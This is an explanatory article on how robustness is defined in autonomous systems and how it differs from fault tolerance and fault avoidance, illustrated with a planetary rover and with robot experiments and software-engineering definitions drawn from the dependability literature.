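# Robustness of autonomous systems: how it is defined, separated from fault tolerance and fault avoidance, and measured

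## What do engineers mean by a dependable system, a fault and an autonomous system?

The study of robustness in autonomous systems draws on two older fields, dependable computing and robotics. Dependable computing developed around machines that people have to rely on, such as railway signalling and aircraft controls. In robotics, machines often encounter situations their builders did not anticipate. Engineers in both fields want a machine to keep working when things go wrong, but they began with different vocabularies, and the terms do not correspond exactly.

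Most of the terms come from computing. A joint committee of two professional bodies began to standardise them in 1980, and the usual reference today is the 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. At about the same time, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues applied the terms to robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*.

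One example of an autonomous system is the planetary rover that Powell, Arlat and colleagues simulated in *Tolerance of Design Faults* (2011). The rover had to photograph rocks at known coordinates, send data to an orbiter during fixed communication windows, and return to where it started. The hardest mission had five rocks and four communication windows, and took place on a grid 12 metres square with five long, thin obstacles that the rover did not know about in advance.

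### From fault to failure

A system's function is what its makers and users intend it to do, and correct service is behaviour that carries out that function. A failure is an event in which the system departs from correct service, for example when the rover misses a photograph or the orbiter passes over and receives nothing. An error is the part of the system's state that can lead to a failure. A fault is what somebody judges or supposes to be the cause of the error.

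Suppose a programmer tells the rover's planning software that the camera needs 10 seconds to turn, when it really needs 40. The wrong number is a fault. While the rover only drives, the fault is dormant. It becomes active when the software uses the number to schedule a photograph just before a communication window. The rover's memory now holds a timetable that the camera cannot keep. That timetable is an error, though nobody outside the rover could notice anything wrong yet. The rover fails when the orbiter rises and the data stay on board because the camera is still turning.

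An error does not always cause a failure. If the rover meets an obstacle and draws up a new timetable, it may overwrite the bad one before the error does any harm. The chain also repeats from one level to the next. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, and the rover's silence is an external fault for the computers on Earth waiting for the data. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

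The word "judges" in the definition also matters, because an investigator could blame the incorrect number, the programmer's slip or the review that missed it. Lussier and colleagues divide faults into physical (a worn motor), design (the incorrect number) and interaction (an operator who sends the wrong coordinates). Avižienis and colleagues classify faults in more detail, using eight two-way criteria, such as whether a fault is natural or human-made, and find 31 likely combinations out of a possible 256.

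Avižienis and colleagues also define failure as a departure from the system's function, not from its written specification. If a rover takes every photograph at the specified place and time, but with its own shadow across the rock, it has met its specification but the photographs are no use to a geologist. They would attribute this failure to a fault in the specification. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, and may then dispute it.

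### Dependability and its attributes

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Avižienis and colleagues add a second definition that is easier to apply: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A rover that misses one window in fifty may pass that test. One that drives off a cliff once does not. The idea covers several attributes:

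- Availability is readiness for correct service at a given moment: the radio works when the orbiter comes over.
- Reliability is correct service without a break over a period: the rover gets through the whole drive.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings: a rover on trial in a test yard does not run over a technician.
- Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system: nothing corrupts the stored map.
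- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications: controllers on Earth can send new software.
- Confidentiality, which matters for security, is the absence of unauthorised disclosure: strangers cannot read the rover's transmissions.

These can pull against each other. A rover that halts at every odd sensor reading is very safe and hardly ever available.

### Four means, in two pairs

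Engineers have four ways to make a system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults out, through design rules, modular software or programming languages that reject certain mistakes. Fault removal finds and corrects the faults that get in anyway. For the rover, this could mean proving properties of the software without running it, or running hundreds of simulated missions. Engineers check again after each correction, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

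Fault tolerance means delivering correct service despite faults. Fault forecasting means estimating how many faults remain, how often they will become active and what the consequences will be. To do this, engineers rank the ways a system can fail. For example, losing the only radio is worse than losing one of two cameras. They also derive probabilities from tests, failure records or mathematical models.

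Fault prevention and fault removal together make up fault avoidance, which aims to build a system without faults. Fault tolerance and fault forecasting make up fault acceptance, which assumes that some faults will remain. Powell and colleagues call avoidance a laudable objective, but say engineers can hardly guarantee it for a non-trivial system when a failure would be extremely costly. Engineers have another reason not to rely on avoidance alone for a planetary rover, because nobody can repair its remaining hardware faults once it has left Earth.

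Avoidance is still needed alongside acceptance, because software that tolerates faults has faults of its own, which somebody must prevent, find and count. Avižienis and colleagues also group the means another way, pairing prevention with tolerance, which provide trustworthy service, and removal with forecasting, which give grounds for confidence in that service. The split between avoidance and acceptance is the one that matters for robots, because Lussier and colleagues built on it.

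### How a system tolerates a fault

Fault tolerance usually begins with error detection. A watchdog timer raises an alarm when a component does not report in time. A reasonableness check rejects impossible values, such as a speed above the rover's maximum. Two identical units can do the same calculation and compare results. These checks run while the system is working. Others run while it is idle, often at power-up, and look for errors and faults that have not yet had visible effects.

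Recovery comes next, and it has to deal with the error first. There are three ways to do that:

- Rollback returns the system to a state that it saved earlier, known as a checkpoint. If the rover's planning software crashes, the computer reloads the last good copy of its data. This takes time and memory, and it suits tight deadlines badly. It also does nothing about the physical world: reloading the data does not move the wheels back to where they were.
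- Rollforward takes the system to a new state from which it can carry on, perhaps with reduced service. The rover could give up the remaining photographs and keep only the radio and the drive home.
- Compensation uses redundancy in the erroneous state itself to work out the right one. A code with spare bits can restore a damaged image.

The fault may remain after the error is gone. The system then has to diagnose the fault, isolate the faulty part, reconfigure itself to work without that part, for example by switching to a second camera, and restart whatever needs restarting.

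Compensation can also run all the time, whether or not anything has detected an error. Engineers call this masking, and they usually do it by majority vote among three units. If each unit gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01 that is about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth of the error probability of a single unit, provided the voter itself works. Powell and colleagues describe the use of masking in the computer that controls the signals and switches at Rome's Termini station. Three sections vote, and a separate device cuts off the transmitter of any section that disagrees with the other two. The cut-off matters because, with voting alone, the output stays correct after one unit fails, and nobody learns that the protection is gone until a second unit fails.

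The arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. Three copies of the rover's software with the same wrong camera time will produce the same bad timetable. To protect against design faults, the copies have to differ in design, so the Termini sections run programs written by separate teams in different languages. Each flight-control computer on the Airbus 320 also runs two differently designed programs, but instead of voting, it isolates its own output if their results differ. But Powell and colleagues ruled out voting between a robot's planners because a single problem often has many very different valid plans, so a difference between plans doesn't show that either is wrong.

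Engineers measure a mechanism's effectiveness by its coverage, the probability that it works given that a fault of the kind it is meant for has occurred. Coverage falls when the mechanism has bugs, and it falls just as much when the faults that occur are not the ones the engineers assumed.

### What makes a system autonomous

Lussier and colleagues found phrases like "ability to self-manage" too loose and defined an autonomous system by what it does. It selects and executes actions by means of one or more of four functions, and it may also learn:

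- Planning chooses and orders actions to reach a goal: which rock first, and when to stop for the orbiter.
- Execution control turns the plan into simpler tasks, supervises them and reacts when one goes wrong.
- Situation recognition works out the circumstances the system is in, such as loose sand under the wheels.
- Diagnosis identifies what is wrong inside the system, generally after it has detected an error.
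- Learning uses past runs to improve the models that the other functions rely on.

NASA's Perseverance rover uses a planner of this sort on Mars. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how the planner makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy. The software reached the rover in late 2023 and has raised science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

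Engineers usually organise these functions in three layers, largely because a simpler scheme failed. Until about 1985, most researchers used a sequential design in which sensors fed a model of the world, a planner worked on the model, and another program carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts that planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime, and that when one step turned out unexpectedly, the robot went on with the remaining steps in the wrong place. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the opposite approach, which replaced plans with a stack of simple reactions to the sensors. Those robots were fast, but their designers had trouble extending them to harder tasks. Around 1991, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at the three-layer design as a compromise between the two approaches.

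The functional layer, at the bottom, connects sensors to motors in fast loops, such as one that drives towards a point without hitting anything. The executive layer above it chooses which loop to run, keeps track of what has happened and tries something else when a task fails. If it runs out of alternatives, it passes the problem up to the decisional layer, which makes the plans. Gat explains that there are three layers because they differ in the information they store: almost none at the bottom, memories of the past in the middle and predictions of the future at the top. Gat also wanted the bottom loops to detect their own failures, since loops that never fail are impossible on a real robot.

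This became the dominant design, as Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical Agentic AI*, and over time the middle layer did more of the precondition checking and failure recovery. Learned controllers depart from this design. In the vision-language-action models that Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) survey in *Weights or Skills?*, one large network maps camera images and instructions directly to movements, and its competence is stored in trained weights that nobody can read as a program. Some recent models, such as *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), again separate planning, prediction and action, but divide them between trained networks.

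In the layered design, a decisional mechanism chooses the actions. It consists of knowledge and a procedure that reasons with that knowledge to produce a plan. For the rover's planner, the knowledge is a model that lists the objects in its world, the possible actions and the constraints on them. The wrong camera time was a fault in this knowledge. Even a procedure with no mistakes can fail to produce a plan, because the search can take far longer than the time the rover has. Designers therefore use shortcuts that sometimes miss a plan that exists.

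### When nothing is broken

Now suppose the camera time is right, every motor turns and the software does what its designers intended, but an unmapped ridge lies across the route. The rover takes a long detour and misses the orbiter. The service has failed, so on the standard account there should be a fault somewhere.

Avižienis and colleagues allow for external faults, including natural ones such as solar flares, but they say an external fault does harm through a vulnerability, which is itself an internal fault. (They call the vulnerability necessary in one passage and only usually necessary in another.) With a solar flare, the vulnerability is the electronics' lack of shielding. With the ridge, it would have to be something like "the specification left out ridges". This answer is unsatisfying because engineers can nearly always find such an omission afterwards. It blames the designers for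 not knowing what nobody knew, and it makes "fault" cover everything a rover cannot do. It also leaves open what engineers should call the trouble when nothing in the rover is broken, and what they should call the ability to cope with it.

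## How does robustness differ from fault tolerance and fault avoidance?

Roboticists usually call coping with an unmapped ridge robustness. They adopted the word because robots work in open environments, where conditions vary greatly from one run to the next, but its meaning was vague. When Lussier and colleagues at LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory in Toulouse, looked for a definition in 2004, they found that the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems, had recorded seventeen from different sciences. They read all seventeen as versions of one idea, delivering correct service despite situations that may be adverse, and sorted the definitions by the situations they cover.

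### Four kinds of situation tolerance

An adverse situation is any condition outside normal operation that makes correct service harder. Some adverse situations appear in a system's specification and others do not, which gives robustness four possible meanings:

- Tolerance of any situation. The system delivers correct service in normal and adverse situations alike.
- Tolerance of adverse situations. The system delivers correct service outside normal conditions, whether or not the specification mentions them.
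- Tolerance of explicitly specified adverse situations. If the specification says that the rover must climb slopes of 20 degrees, it climbs them.
- Tolerance of unexpected adverse situations, or "extra-tolerance". The rover copes with something its specification never mentions, such as the ridge.

The first of the four readings of robustness covers normal situations, explicitly specified adverse situations and unexpected ones. The second leaves out normal situations, the third covers only the specified adverse ones, and the fourth covers only the unexpected ones.

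Calling a rover robust means something different under each reading. If robustness concerns only *E*, a manufacturer can check it against a document, and a rover that satisfies the whole document is fully robust even if it gets stuck on a ridge the document doesn't cover. If robustness concerns only *U*, nobody can list in advance what the rover has to withstand, because anything listed would then be specified. Under the widest reading, a robust rover must deliver correct service all the time, which is close to plain reliability.

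### Taking the faults out

None of the four readings mentions faults. If robustness means tolerance of adverse situations in general, it includes fault tolerance, because a dead motor puts the rover in an adverse situation just as a ridge does. It also includes the ability to cope with adverse situations when nothing is broken. Lussier and colleagues agree that, strictly speaking, robustness is a superset of fault tolerance.

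They chose a narrower meaning all the same, because they wanted a word for coping with the environment alone. Let *A* be the set of all adverse situations and *F* the set of those due to faults. Fault tolerance concerns *F*. Robustness had concerned the whole of *A*, and now concerns only *A* \ *F*, the situations in *A* that lie outside *F*. The 2004 definitions are these:

- Robustness is the delivery of correct service in "implicitly-defined adverse situations arising due to an uncertain system environment". The examples are an unexpected obstacle and a change in lighting that affects the sensors.
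- Fault tolerance is the delivery of correct service despite "faults affecting system resources". The examples are a flat tyre, a sensor malfunction and a software fault.

Lussier and colleagues do not explain the phrase "implicitly-defined". Presumably it refers to situations that a specification covers only in general terms, such as "rough ground". If the specification lists dust storms by name, getting through one is neither fault tolerance, because a storm is not a fault in the rover's resources, nor robustness, because the storm is explicitly defined. The same five researchers and two more colleagues dropped the phrase in their 2005 survey, *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*. Without it, robustness covers trouble from the environment whether or not the specification lists that trouble.

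The definitions of robustness and fault tolerance can overlap, because the first depends on where a problem comes from and the second on what it affects. If the environment damages a resource, for example, the event meets both definitions.

### Where fault avoidance fits

Fault avoidance is easier to separate from the other two, because it is work people do on a system, mostly before it operates. Fault tolerance and robustness are abilities the system shows while running, although engineers have to build them in beforehand.

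| | When it acts | Against what | On the rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault avoidance | Before operation, and again whenever engineers correct the software | Faults that people might introduce or have already introduced | A reviewer finds the wrong camera time and corrects it |
| Fault tolerance | During operation | Faults in the rover's own hardware and software | The rover switches to its second camera when the first one dies |
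| Robustness | During operation | An uncertain environment | The rover finds a way round the ridge and still meets the orbiter |

An engineer can combine robustness, fault tolerance and fault avoidance. For example, removing bugs from the software that finds a way around ridges makes the rover more robust. Lussier and colleagues describe robustness and fault tolerance as "non-exclusive" approaches to dependability.

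The 2005 survey discusses the four means of dependability first and robustness last. This order could suggest that robustness is a fifth means, but the survey does not make it one. All four means deal with faults, and robustness in the narrow sense concerns situations in which there is no fault to deal with. (Computing specialists file it elsewhere again: Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, treat robustness as a secondary attribute, dependability with respect to external faults.)

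### Correct service and acceptable service

The 2004 definitions both require correct service, which is a hard standard to apply to a situation that nobody foresaw. For the rover, correct service means completing the whole five-rock mission. If the ridge forces a long detour, the rover might skip two of the rocks, send the data it has and return home. It would fall short of its specification, but the operators may decide, once they see the ridge, that it did as well as could reasonably be expected. This is acceptable service, meaning behaviour in an unforeseen situation that falls short of the specification but that the user later judges good enough.

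Acceptable service differs from a reduced service that the designers planned. Avižienis and colleagues note that a specification may name degraded modes, such as slow, limited or emergency service, and they class a drop into one of these modes as a partial failure. If the rover's specification said that three photographs were enough when one camera failed, an engineer could check before launch that the rover could take three, but nobody could make that check for the ridge.

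Designers can't specify in advance what the rover should still achieve after a fault they didn't foresee, just as they can't for an unforeseen obstacle. The looser standard therefore applies to both. It comes up more often in discussions of robustness because designers usually know less about the terrain than about their own machine.

When people judge outcomes in hindsight, a manufacturer can call almost any outcome short of disaster acceptable. A geologist who wanted the fifth rock may also disagree with the engineer who wanted the rover back about whether the outcome was acceptable. Testing robustness therefore requires setting a minimum standard beforehand, for example that the rover must always return.

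Some later roboticists adopted a looser standard. Durand, Godary-Dejean and colleagues (2010), in *Global Methodology in Control Architecture to improve Mobile Robot Reliability*, used both LAAS definitions but replaced "correct service" with "suitable service". In a companion paper, *Fault Tolerance Enhancement using Autonomy Adaptation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2010), they argued that robots cannot handle every malfunction or adverse situation, and that an operator's help would long remain the only way to deliver "an acceptable service". On that view, a robot can perform acceptably by calling an operator, which is a much weaker requirement than the one in the LAAS definitions.

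### Five cases on a rover

A rover getting past an unexpected obstacle is the clearest case of robustness. Every part of the rover works as intended, and the problem ends once the rover is past the obstacle.

A flat tyre, for instance on a rover being tested on Earth, is one of the LAAS examples of a fault, since the tyre is one of the rover's resources. But if an unexpected sharp stone punctured it, the problem also came from an uncertain environment. It seems best to classify the problem by what the rover has to deal with now. It has already passed the stone but still has a flat tyre, so this is a matter for fault tolerance.

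When a low sun shines into a rover's camera, the glare turns the image white. Lussier and colleagues count changes in lighting under robustness, which fits this case because the camera would pass any bench test and the image returns when the rover turns away. An engineer who thinks the camera should have had a lens hood could still call the missing hood a fault.

Dust on the lens is harder to classify. It comes from the environment, as glare does, but it stays with the rover, as the flat tyre does, and turning away doesn't help. Coping with it is fault tolerance if the camera includes the clean surface of its lens, since a dusty camera is then a degraded part, but robustness if the dust is only a piece of the surroundings. The definitions allow either reading because they set no boundary between the camera and its surroundings. Lussier and colleagues admit that it is "not always easy" to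 tell the two kinds of situation apart, especially for input and output devices, and they treat the problem as beyond their scope. This is a large exception, because input and output devices are the sensors and motors, where the environment acts on a robot.

Field records have the same problem. *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* (Crestani and Godary-Dejean, 2012) summarises an analysis by Carlson and Murphy of 24 ground robots, used mainly in search and rescue and military operations. The sensor failures in the summary include incorrect lighting as well as moisture, dirt and mud on lenses. Nobody can tell from such a category how often a sensor had broken and how often its surroundings had kept an intact sensor from working.

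In the last case, the designers knew that the rover would meet loose sand, and the specification mentions it, but nobody gave the planner a procedure for getting out. Although the sand is part of the environment, the gap in the planner's knowledge is a design fault. Lussier and colleagues assign incorrect or incomplete knowledge to fault tolerance if it comes from a deficiency in the system, and to robustness if the rover had no way to observe the fact in question. For example, a ridge missing from the map calls for robustness if no instrument ever had a clear view of it, but for fault tolerance if a bug erased it, even though the rover has the same map in both cases.

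### Is every surprise a design fault?

The sand and the ridge differ only in that the designers knew about the sand. A critic can therefore challenge the whole distinction between robustness and fault tolerance. A fault is whatever somebody judges to have caused the error, so an investigator can blame the missed orbiter on the planner, which made no allowance for ridges, instead of on the ridge. That omission is a design fault, and the investigator can find a similar one whenever the rover handles an obstacle, light or weather badly. The LAAS group seems to accept this point, since it had a term for such omissions, "neglected situations".

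If the critic is right, robustness adds nothing to fault avoidance and fault tolerance. Any failure of the rover on a ridge is due to a design fault, and any success means the designers avoided that fault, so robustness is the same as fault avoidance. The critic can also call the ridge an external fault, as the standard vocabulary allows, which makes coping with it fault tolerance.

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* partly supports the critic. Avižienis and colleagues count the results of deliberate decisions made without malice as faults, including compromises to save money or maintain performance. They note that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after it has led to an unacceptable failure. By this standard, designers who left ridges out of the model to keep the planner fast introduced a fault, even if the choice seemed sensible at the time.

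The critic has shown that people can describe an unhandled obstacle as a design fault, but not that they must. If the wrong camera time caused an error, the cause can be traced back to a programmer's mistake, then to poor training, and so on without end. In the same paper, Avižienis and colleagues write that fault is "a concept that serves to stop recursion". It is the cause at which somebody decides to stop asking, and they say that this cause may vary with the viewpoint, so a maintenance engineer, a developer and a semiconductor physicist may each settle on a different one. During the mission, an operator has good reason to stop at the ridge, because the operator can change the route but not the design. The team that builds the next rover has good reason to go on to the planner.

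If the answer depends on the viewpoint, the line between robustness and fault tolerance depends on more than the rover, and two careful engineers may draw it in different places. A stricter definition of a fault might narrow the disagreement. In *What is a fault?*, Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues proposed a more formal definition to replace the "adjudged or hypothesized cause", but theirs is for software products and offers little help in classifying dust on a lens.

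Whether it helps to call an obstacle a design fault also depends on when the judgement is made. Before launch, telling engineers that their planner neglects some situation nobody has thought of doesn't help, because they don't know which situation to add. After the mission, they know to add ridges to the model and the specification, so a situation that was unexpected for the first rover is explicitly specified for the second. If the second rover then has no procedure for ridges, its planner has a fault, just as with the sand. Redescribing the obstacle as a design fault is therefore good practice in the review after a failure.

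### Different remedies, different tests

The practical case for keeping the distinction is that engineers need different remedies for the two kinds of trouble, and different tests.

Suppose two rovers each plan a route straight through a ridge, the first because its planning model contains a mistake and the second because nobody knew the ridge was there. *Fault tolerant planning* describes a remedy for the first rover. The robot has several different planning models and four complementary mechanisms for detecting planning errors. When these detect an error, the robot can recover by using another model. Extra models would not help the second rover, because the ridge would be missing from all of them. It needs sensors that can detect the ridge and the ability to change its plan on the way.

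Lussier and colleagues similarly write that fault tolerance relies mainly on redundancy, while robustness consists mainly of functional diversity, compensation for uncertainty, and new decisions when the old ones stop working. Functional diversity means having several different ways to do one job, such as using a camera, a laser and a bumper to find obstacles.

In practice, the same remedy can provide both robustness and fault tolerance. A robot that has a laser and a bumper as well as a camera can still find obstacles when glare blinds the camera or when the camera breaks. Lussier and colleagues compare execution control, which tries an alternative when a task fails, with the recovery block, an established technique against software design faults. In a recovery block, a second version of a program takes over if the first one's result fails a check. The alternative task in execution control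 may help whether the first attempt failed because of a loose wheel or loose sand. A designer who adds it gains some robustness and some fault tolerance, but could not easily say how much of each.

Robustness and fault tolerance are easier to tell apart by how they are tested. *Fault tolerant planning* introduced faults into the planning models and ran real robot software on simulated hardware. Its mechanisms greatly improved reliability, with no significant effect on performance. A robustness test leaves a rover's software and hardware unchanged and changes its environment, for example by adding ridges or lowering the sun. A rover could do well on one test and badly on the other, and a single combined score would hide this.

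Testers also have an advantage over investigators because they know what they changed. A tester who puts dust on the rover's lens can report how the rover then performed without having to decide whether dust is a fault.

### An obstacle that looked like a fault

Outside a controlled test, the cause has to be found first, and the robot may be unable to find it. Durand and colleagues had a small wheeled robot drive about 50 metres through their laboratory to deliver an object from one office to another. The robot had a map and estimated its position with a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps many guesses about where the robot is and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. Separate software compared the filter's estimate with the distance the wheels had turned.

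On the way, the robot met an obstacle that was not on the map, and the particle filter lost track of the robot's position while it was manoeuvring to avoid the obstacle. Durand and colleagues recorded this as a serious localisation fault because the robot was lost and could not identify the reason. The robot requested help, and an operator saw the obstacle through its camera and gave it a new path. In the companion paper, they add that the robot had identified an uncharted obstacle as a possible cause, since it had been driving back along its own path, but could not rule out a localisation problem.

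By the LAAS definitions, this was a robustness problem, because the surroundings did not match the map and nothing in the robot had broken. But the robot could detect only an error in its position estimate, which a fault could also have caused. A person had to look at a camera image to tell whether the cause was a fault or the surroundings. Designers and testers can use the distinction when they plan their work, but a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second often can't.

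Later in the same run, the robot permanently lost its sonar sensors, one of the faults the experimenters had arranged deliberately. Without sonar, it could not avoid obstacles or use its particle filter, so it slowed down and continued using wheel measurements alone. It then bumped into an obstacle, and the operator had to take over. The robot's response to the sonar failure was fault tolerance, and it worked up to a point, but the robot could no longer handle an ordinary obstacle of the kind it could have avoided with working sonar. Engineers who test for faults and for difficult surroundings separately will miss combinations like this one.

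### How later papers changed the distinction

The Montpellier researchers who ran this experiment started from the LAAS definitions and gradually moved away from them. In 2010 they distinguished robustness from fault tolerance by "the location of the problem". But *Global Methodology* lists the environment as one of six domains in which the causes of failures lie, along with sensors, effectors, power, human design and the control architecture. They said there that they would not distinguish between fault, error and failure.

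Two years later Crestani and Godary-Dejean credited Lussier with the distinction but described robustness as fault tolerance restricted to adverse situations that arise from a variable environment. This made robustness a part of fault tolerance, although Lussier and colleagues had first treated robustness as the larger category and later treated the two as separate. Crestani and Godary-Dejean also listed an "exogenous event fault" among their fault types, for unpredictable changes in the environment. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre, 2015) no longer treats robustness as a separate category. The environment is still one of its six headings for the causes of failures, but the heading now covers only problems in how the robot perceives its surroundings.

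Merging the two is attractive because one procedure can then handle everything. In the 2015 design, engineers first list how each of the robot's functions can fail, with the causes and severity. Monitoring software on the robot produces yes-or-no signals, and the robot compares their pattern with a table of known faults. Its response ranges with severity from adjusting a parameter, to switching to a simpler mode or asking an operator for help, to ending the mission. A robot that has lost its position can follow this procedure without determining whether a bug or an obstacle is the cause.

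The procedure is limited by its list of faults. Crestani and Godary-Dejean wrote in 2012 that a robot can detect a fault only if engineers are aware that it can occur, so fault forecasting has to come first. An unexpected adverse situation is, by definition, one that the forecast left out. Crestani and colleagues call it unrealistic to think that a robot can consider all possible faults, and when a pattern of signals matches nothing in the table, their robot stops the mission and goes into a safe state. This does little harm in an office, where somebody can go and check on the robot. A planetary rover that did the same at every unlisted ridge would be safe, but it would miss contact with its orbiter and send back very few photographs.

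## What other definitions of robustness are in use, and where do they conflict?

Definitions of robustness differ in what a system must be robust against, which property it must keep, and what standard its behaviour must meet. Lussier and colleagues define robustness as delivering correct service in an uncertain environment, where "correct" means what the system's makers and users intend. Other engineers define it differently, so a rover that stops safely at every ridge it does not recognise is robust by some definitions and not by others.

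### Dependability with respect to external faults

Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. They class it as a secondary attribute because it applies the primary ones, such as reliability and safety, to one class of faults.

Besides difficult terrain, external faults include natural events, such as radiation that penetrates the hardware, a power surge or noise on an input line, and human actions, such as entering wrong data, setting a parameter incorrectly or attacking the system. A rover that rejects an impossible command sent by mistake is therefore robust in this sense. Under the LAAS definitions, the operator's mistake is an interaction fault, so rejecting the command is fault tolerance.

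Whether coping with a fault counts as robustness or fault tolerance also depends on the choice of system boundary. If the rover's camera dies, the planner stops receiving pictures. This fault is external to the planner, so a planner that copes with it is robust. For the rover as a whole, the camera is an internal part, and coping with its loss is fault tolerance. A company that sells planners and a company that builds rovers could therefore correctly describe the same successful test in different terms.

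Avižienis and co-authors defined robustness more narrowly in 2001, as "dependability with respect to erroneous input" (quoted in Kazman, Bianco and colleagues, *Robustness*, Software Engineering Institute, Carnegie Mellon University, 2021). A solar flare that alters the rover's memory is an external fault but not an input, so only the 2004 definition covers it.

Laprie, who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, later reworded its definition of robustness as the "persistence of dependability with respect to external faults" in a set of slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. The slides classify robustness as an "event-based" attribute, and reliability and safety as "property-based". A claim of robustness alone is therefore incomplete, because it refers to events without specifying which property persisted through them. For example, the rover that stops at every ridge remains safe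 but is no longer reliable.

### Invalid inputs and stressful conditions

The standard definition in software engineering comes from a 1990 glossary by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component can function correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The definition reappeared in an international vocabulary in 2017 (Ladkin, 2020, *Robustness of software*), and all ten companies in a 2026 industrial survey accepted it.

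Because robustness is defined as a "degree", Ladkin argues that, strictly, we can say only how robust a system is, not that it is robust. Ladkin also argues that stressful conditions hardly matter for software, because heat can stop a computer but can't change a program's logic. That leaves invalid inputs, and the standard for civil aircraft software defines robustness only in terms of these.

Kazman and colleagues, however, give a spike in load as an example of a stressful environmental condition, and such a spike can make a program miss its deadlines. Ladkin's argument works for a program considered as a list of instructions, but less well for one that shares a processor with other programs and has to finish before the orbiter drops below the horizon.

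An invalid input is also different from a mistaken one. In Ladkin's example, hospital software stores patients' temperatures. A value of −30°C is invalid because no living patient could have that temperature. If a nurse measures 38 and types 36, the entry is wrong but valid. The boundary depends on the specification, so 34 is invalid if the programmer allows values from 35 to 38 but valid if the allowed range is 33 to 40.

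Programmers can use established techniques to guarantee that software never stops with an error while running. Ladkin calls such software perfectly robust in the standard sense, but it would still accept the nurse's input of 36. Similarly, a rover that is perfectly robust in this sense could drive off a cliff if a sensor reported a slope of 10 degrees when the real slope was 40.

Most academic work on robustness deals with limited parts of the IEEE definition, according to *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness* (Shahrokni and Feldt, 2012), which narrowed 9,193 search results to 144 relevant papers. Most of those papers tested existing software or proposed designs, and few dealt with how to specify robustness requirements. This gap is a problem because without a specification nobody can say which inputs are invalid.

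### Acceptable behaviour in a wider range of conditions

Kazman and colleagues describe a broader tradition, in which a robust system keeps working to its specification over a long period despite internal failures, faulty inputs or external stresses. This includes fault tolerance, which the LAAS group excluded. Kazman and colleagues broaden the definition further in their synthesis, where a robust system behaves acceptably in both normal and stressful conditions, can recover from or adapt to states outside its specification, and can adapt to changes in its environment with only minor modification.

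The last condition makes robustness partly a matter of how easily people can change the system. If engineers can add a new sensor to the rover in an afternoon, the rover is robust in this respect, even if it gets stuck on a ridge. Kazman and colleagues acknowledge that robustness in this broad sense potentially cuts across all quality attributes, including performance and maintainability, and they exclude it from their report's main analysis. They also point out that none of the definitions gives a criterion for deciding whether a system is robust enough.

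One of their sources is the computer scientist Gerald Jay Sussman, who defined robust systems in 2008 as having "acceptable behavior over a larger class of situations than was anticipated by their designers". Sussman argued that software engineers make systems brittle by insisting on formal specifications and proofs of correctness, but Ladkin recommends strict methods of this kind as the way to achieve robustness.

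These two definitions conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different situations. The specification rules out invalid inputs, so a programmer can prove in advance that the software will handle them. Sussman was thinking of situations that no specification mentions, where a proof doesn't help. But the proof need not do harm. A rover with proven software for reading messages can still have a flexible planner, unless the work on proofs used up the time and money for building one.

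*Design for Robustness* (2024), a set of Carnegie Mellon course slides, gives a third, more practical definition of robustness, as the ability to provide an acceptable level of service under abnormal conditions, including internal and external faults. Designers have to choose which property to preserve, for example that no patient receives an unsafe dose of radiation, or that 95% of requests get a response within 200 milliseconds.

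The slides describe a case in which this choice mattered, at a hospital in Panama City in 2000. Therapists drew the shapes of the shielding blocks that protect healthy tissue, and software calculated the radiation dose. The doses injured 21 patients, and eight people died. The software company said its program had calculated the correct dose for the input it received. Even if that was true, the system was not robust in the CMU sense, because a user's mistake led to a disaster. Its robustness in the IEEE sense depends on whether the drawings were invalid inputs, and a company that writes its own specification has a lot of influence over that.

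### Five kinds of robustness in cyber-physical systems

A rover is also a cyber-physical system, meaning one in which software controls physical processes. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) summarises a seminar that Fränzle, Kapinski and Prabhakar organised because the engineers who build such systems mean different things by robustness. Mechanical engineers worry about manufacturing tolerances, control engineers about inaccurate values in their models, and security engineers about attacks. The organisers divided robustness into five broad kinds, which one could illustrate on the rover as follows:

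- Input/output robustness: a small error in a distance reading causes only a small error in steering.
- Robustness with respect to system parameters: the rover still drives straight if its wheels are slightly smaller than its software assumes.
- Robustness in real-time implementation: the steering remains stable when the processor delivers a command a few milliseconds late.
- Robustness to unpredictable environments: the rover gets around the ridge.
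- Robustness to faults: it carries on after losing a camera.

Only the fourth kind matches what the LAAS group called robustness, and the fifth is what they called fault tolerance. The first kind replaces correct service with a different requirement. *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems* requires that bounded disturbances have bounded consequences and that the system eventually return to its nominal behaviour once the disturbances disappear. A rover that swerved slightly at each gust of wind and then returned to its route would meet this requirement, even if the swerve spoiled a photograph.

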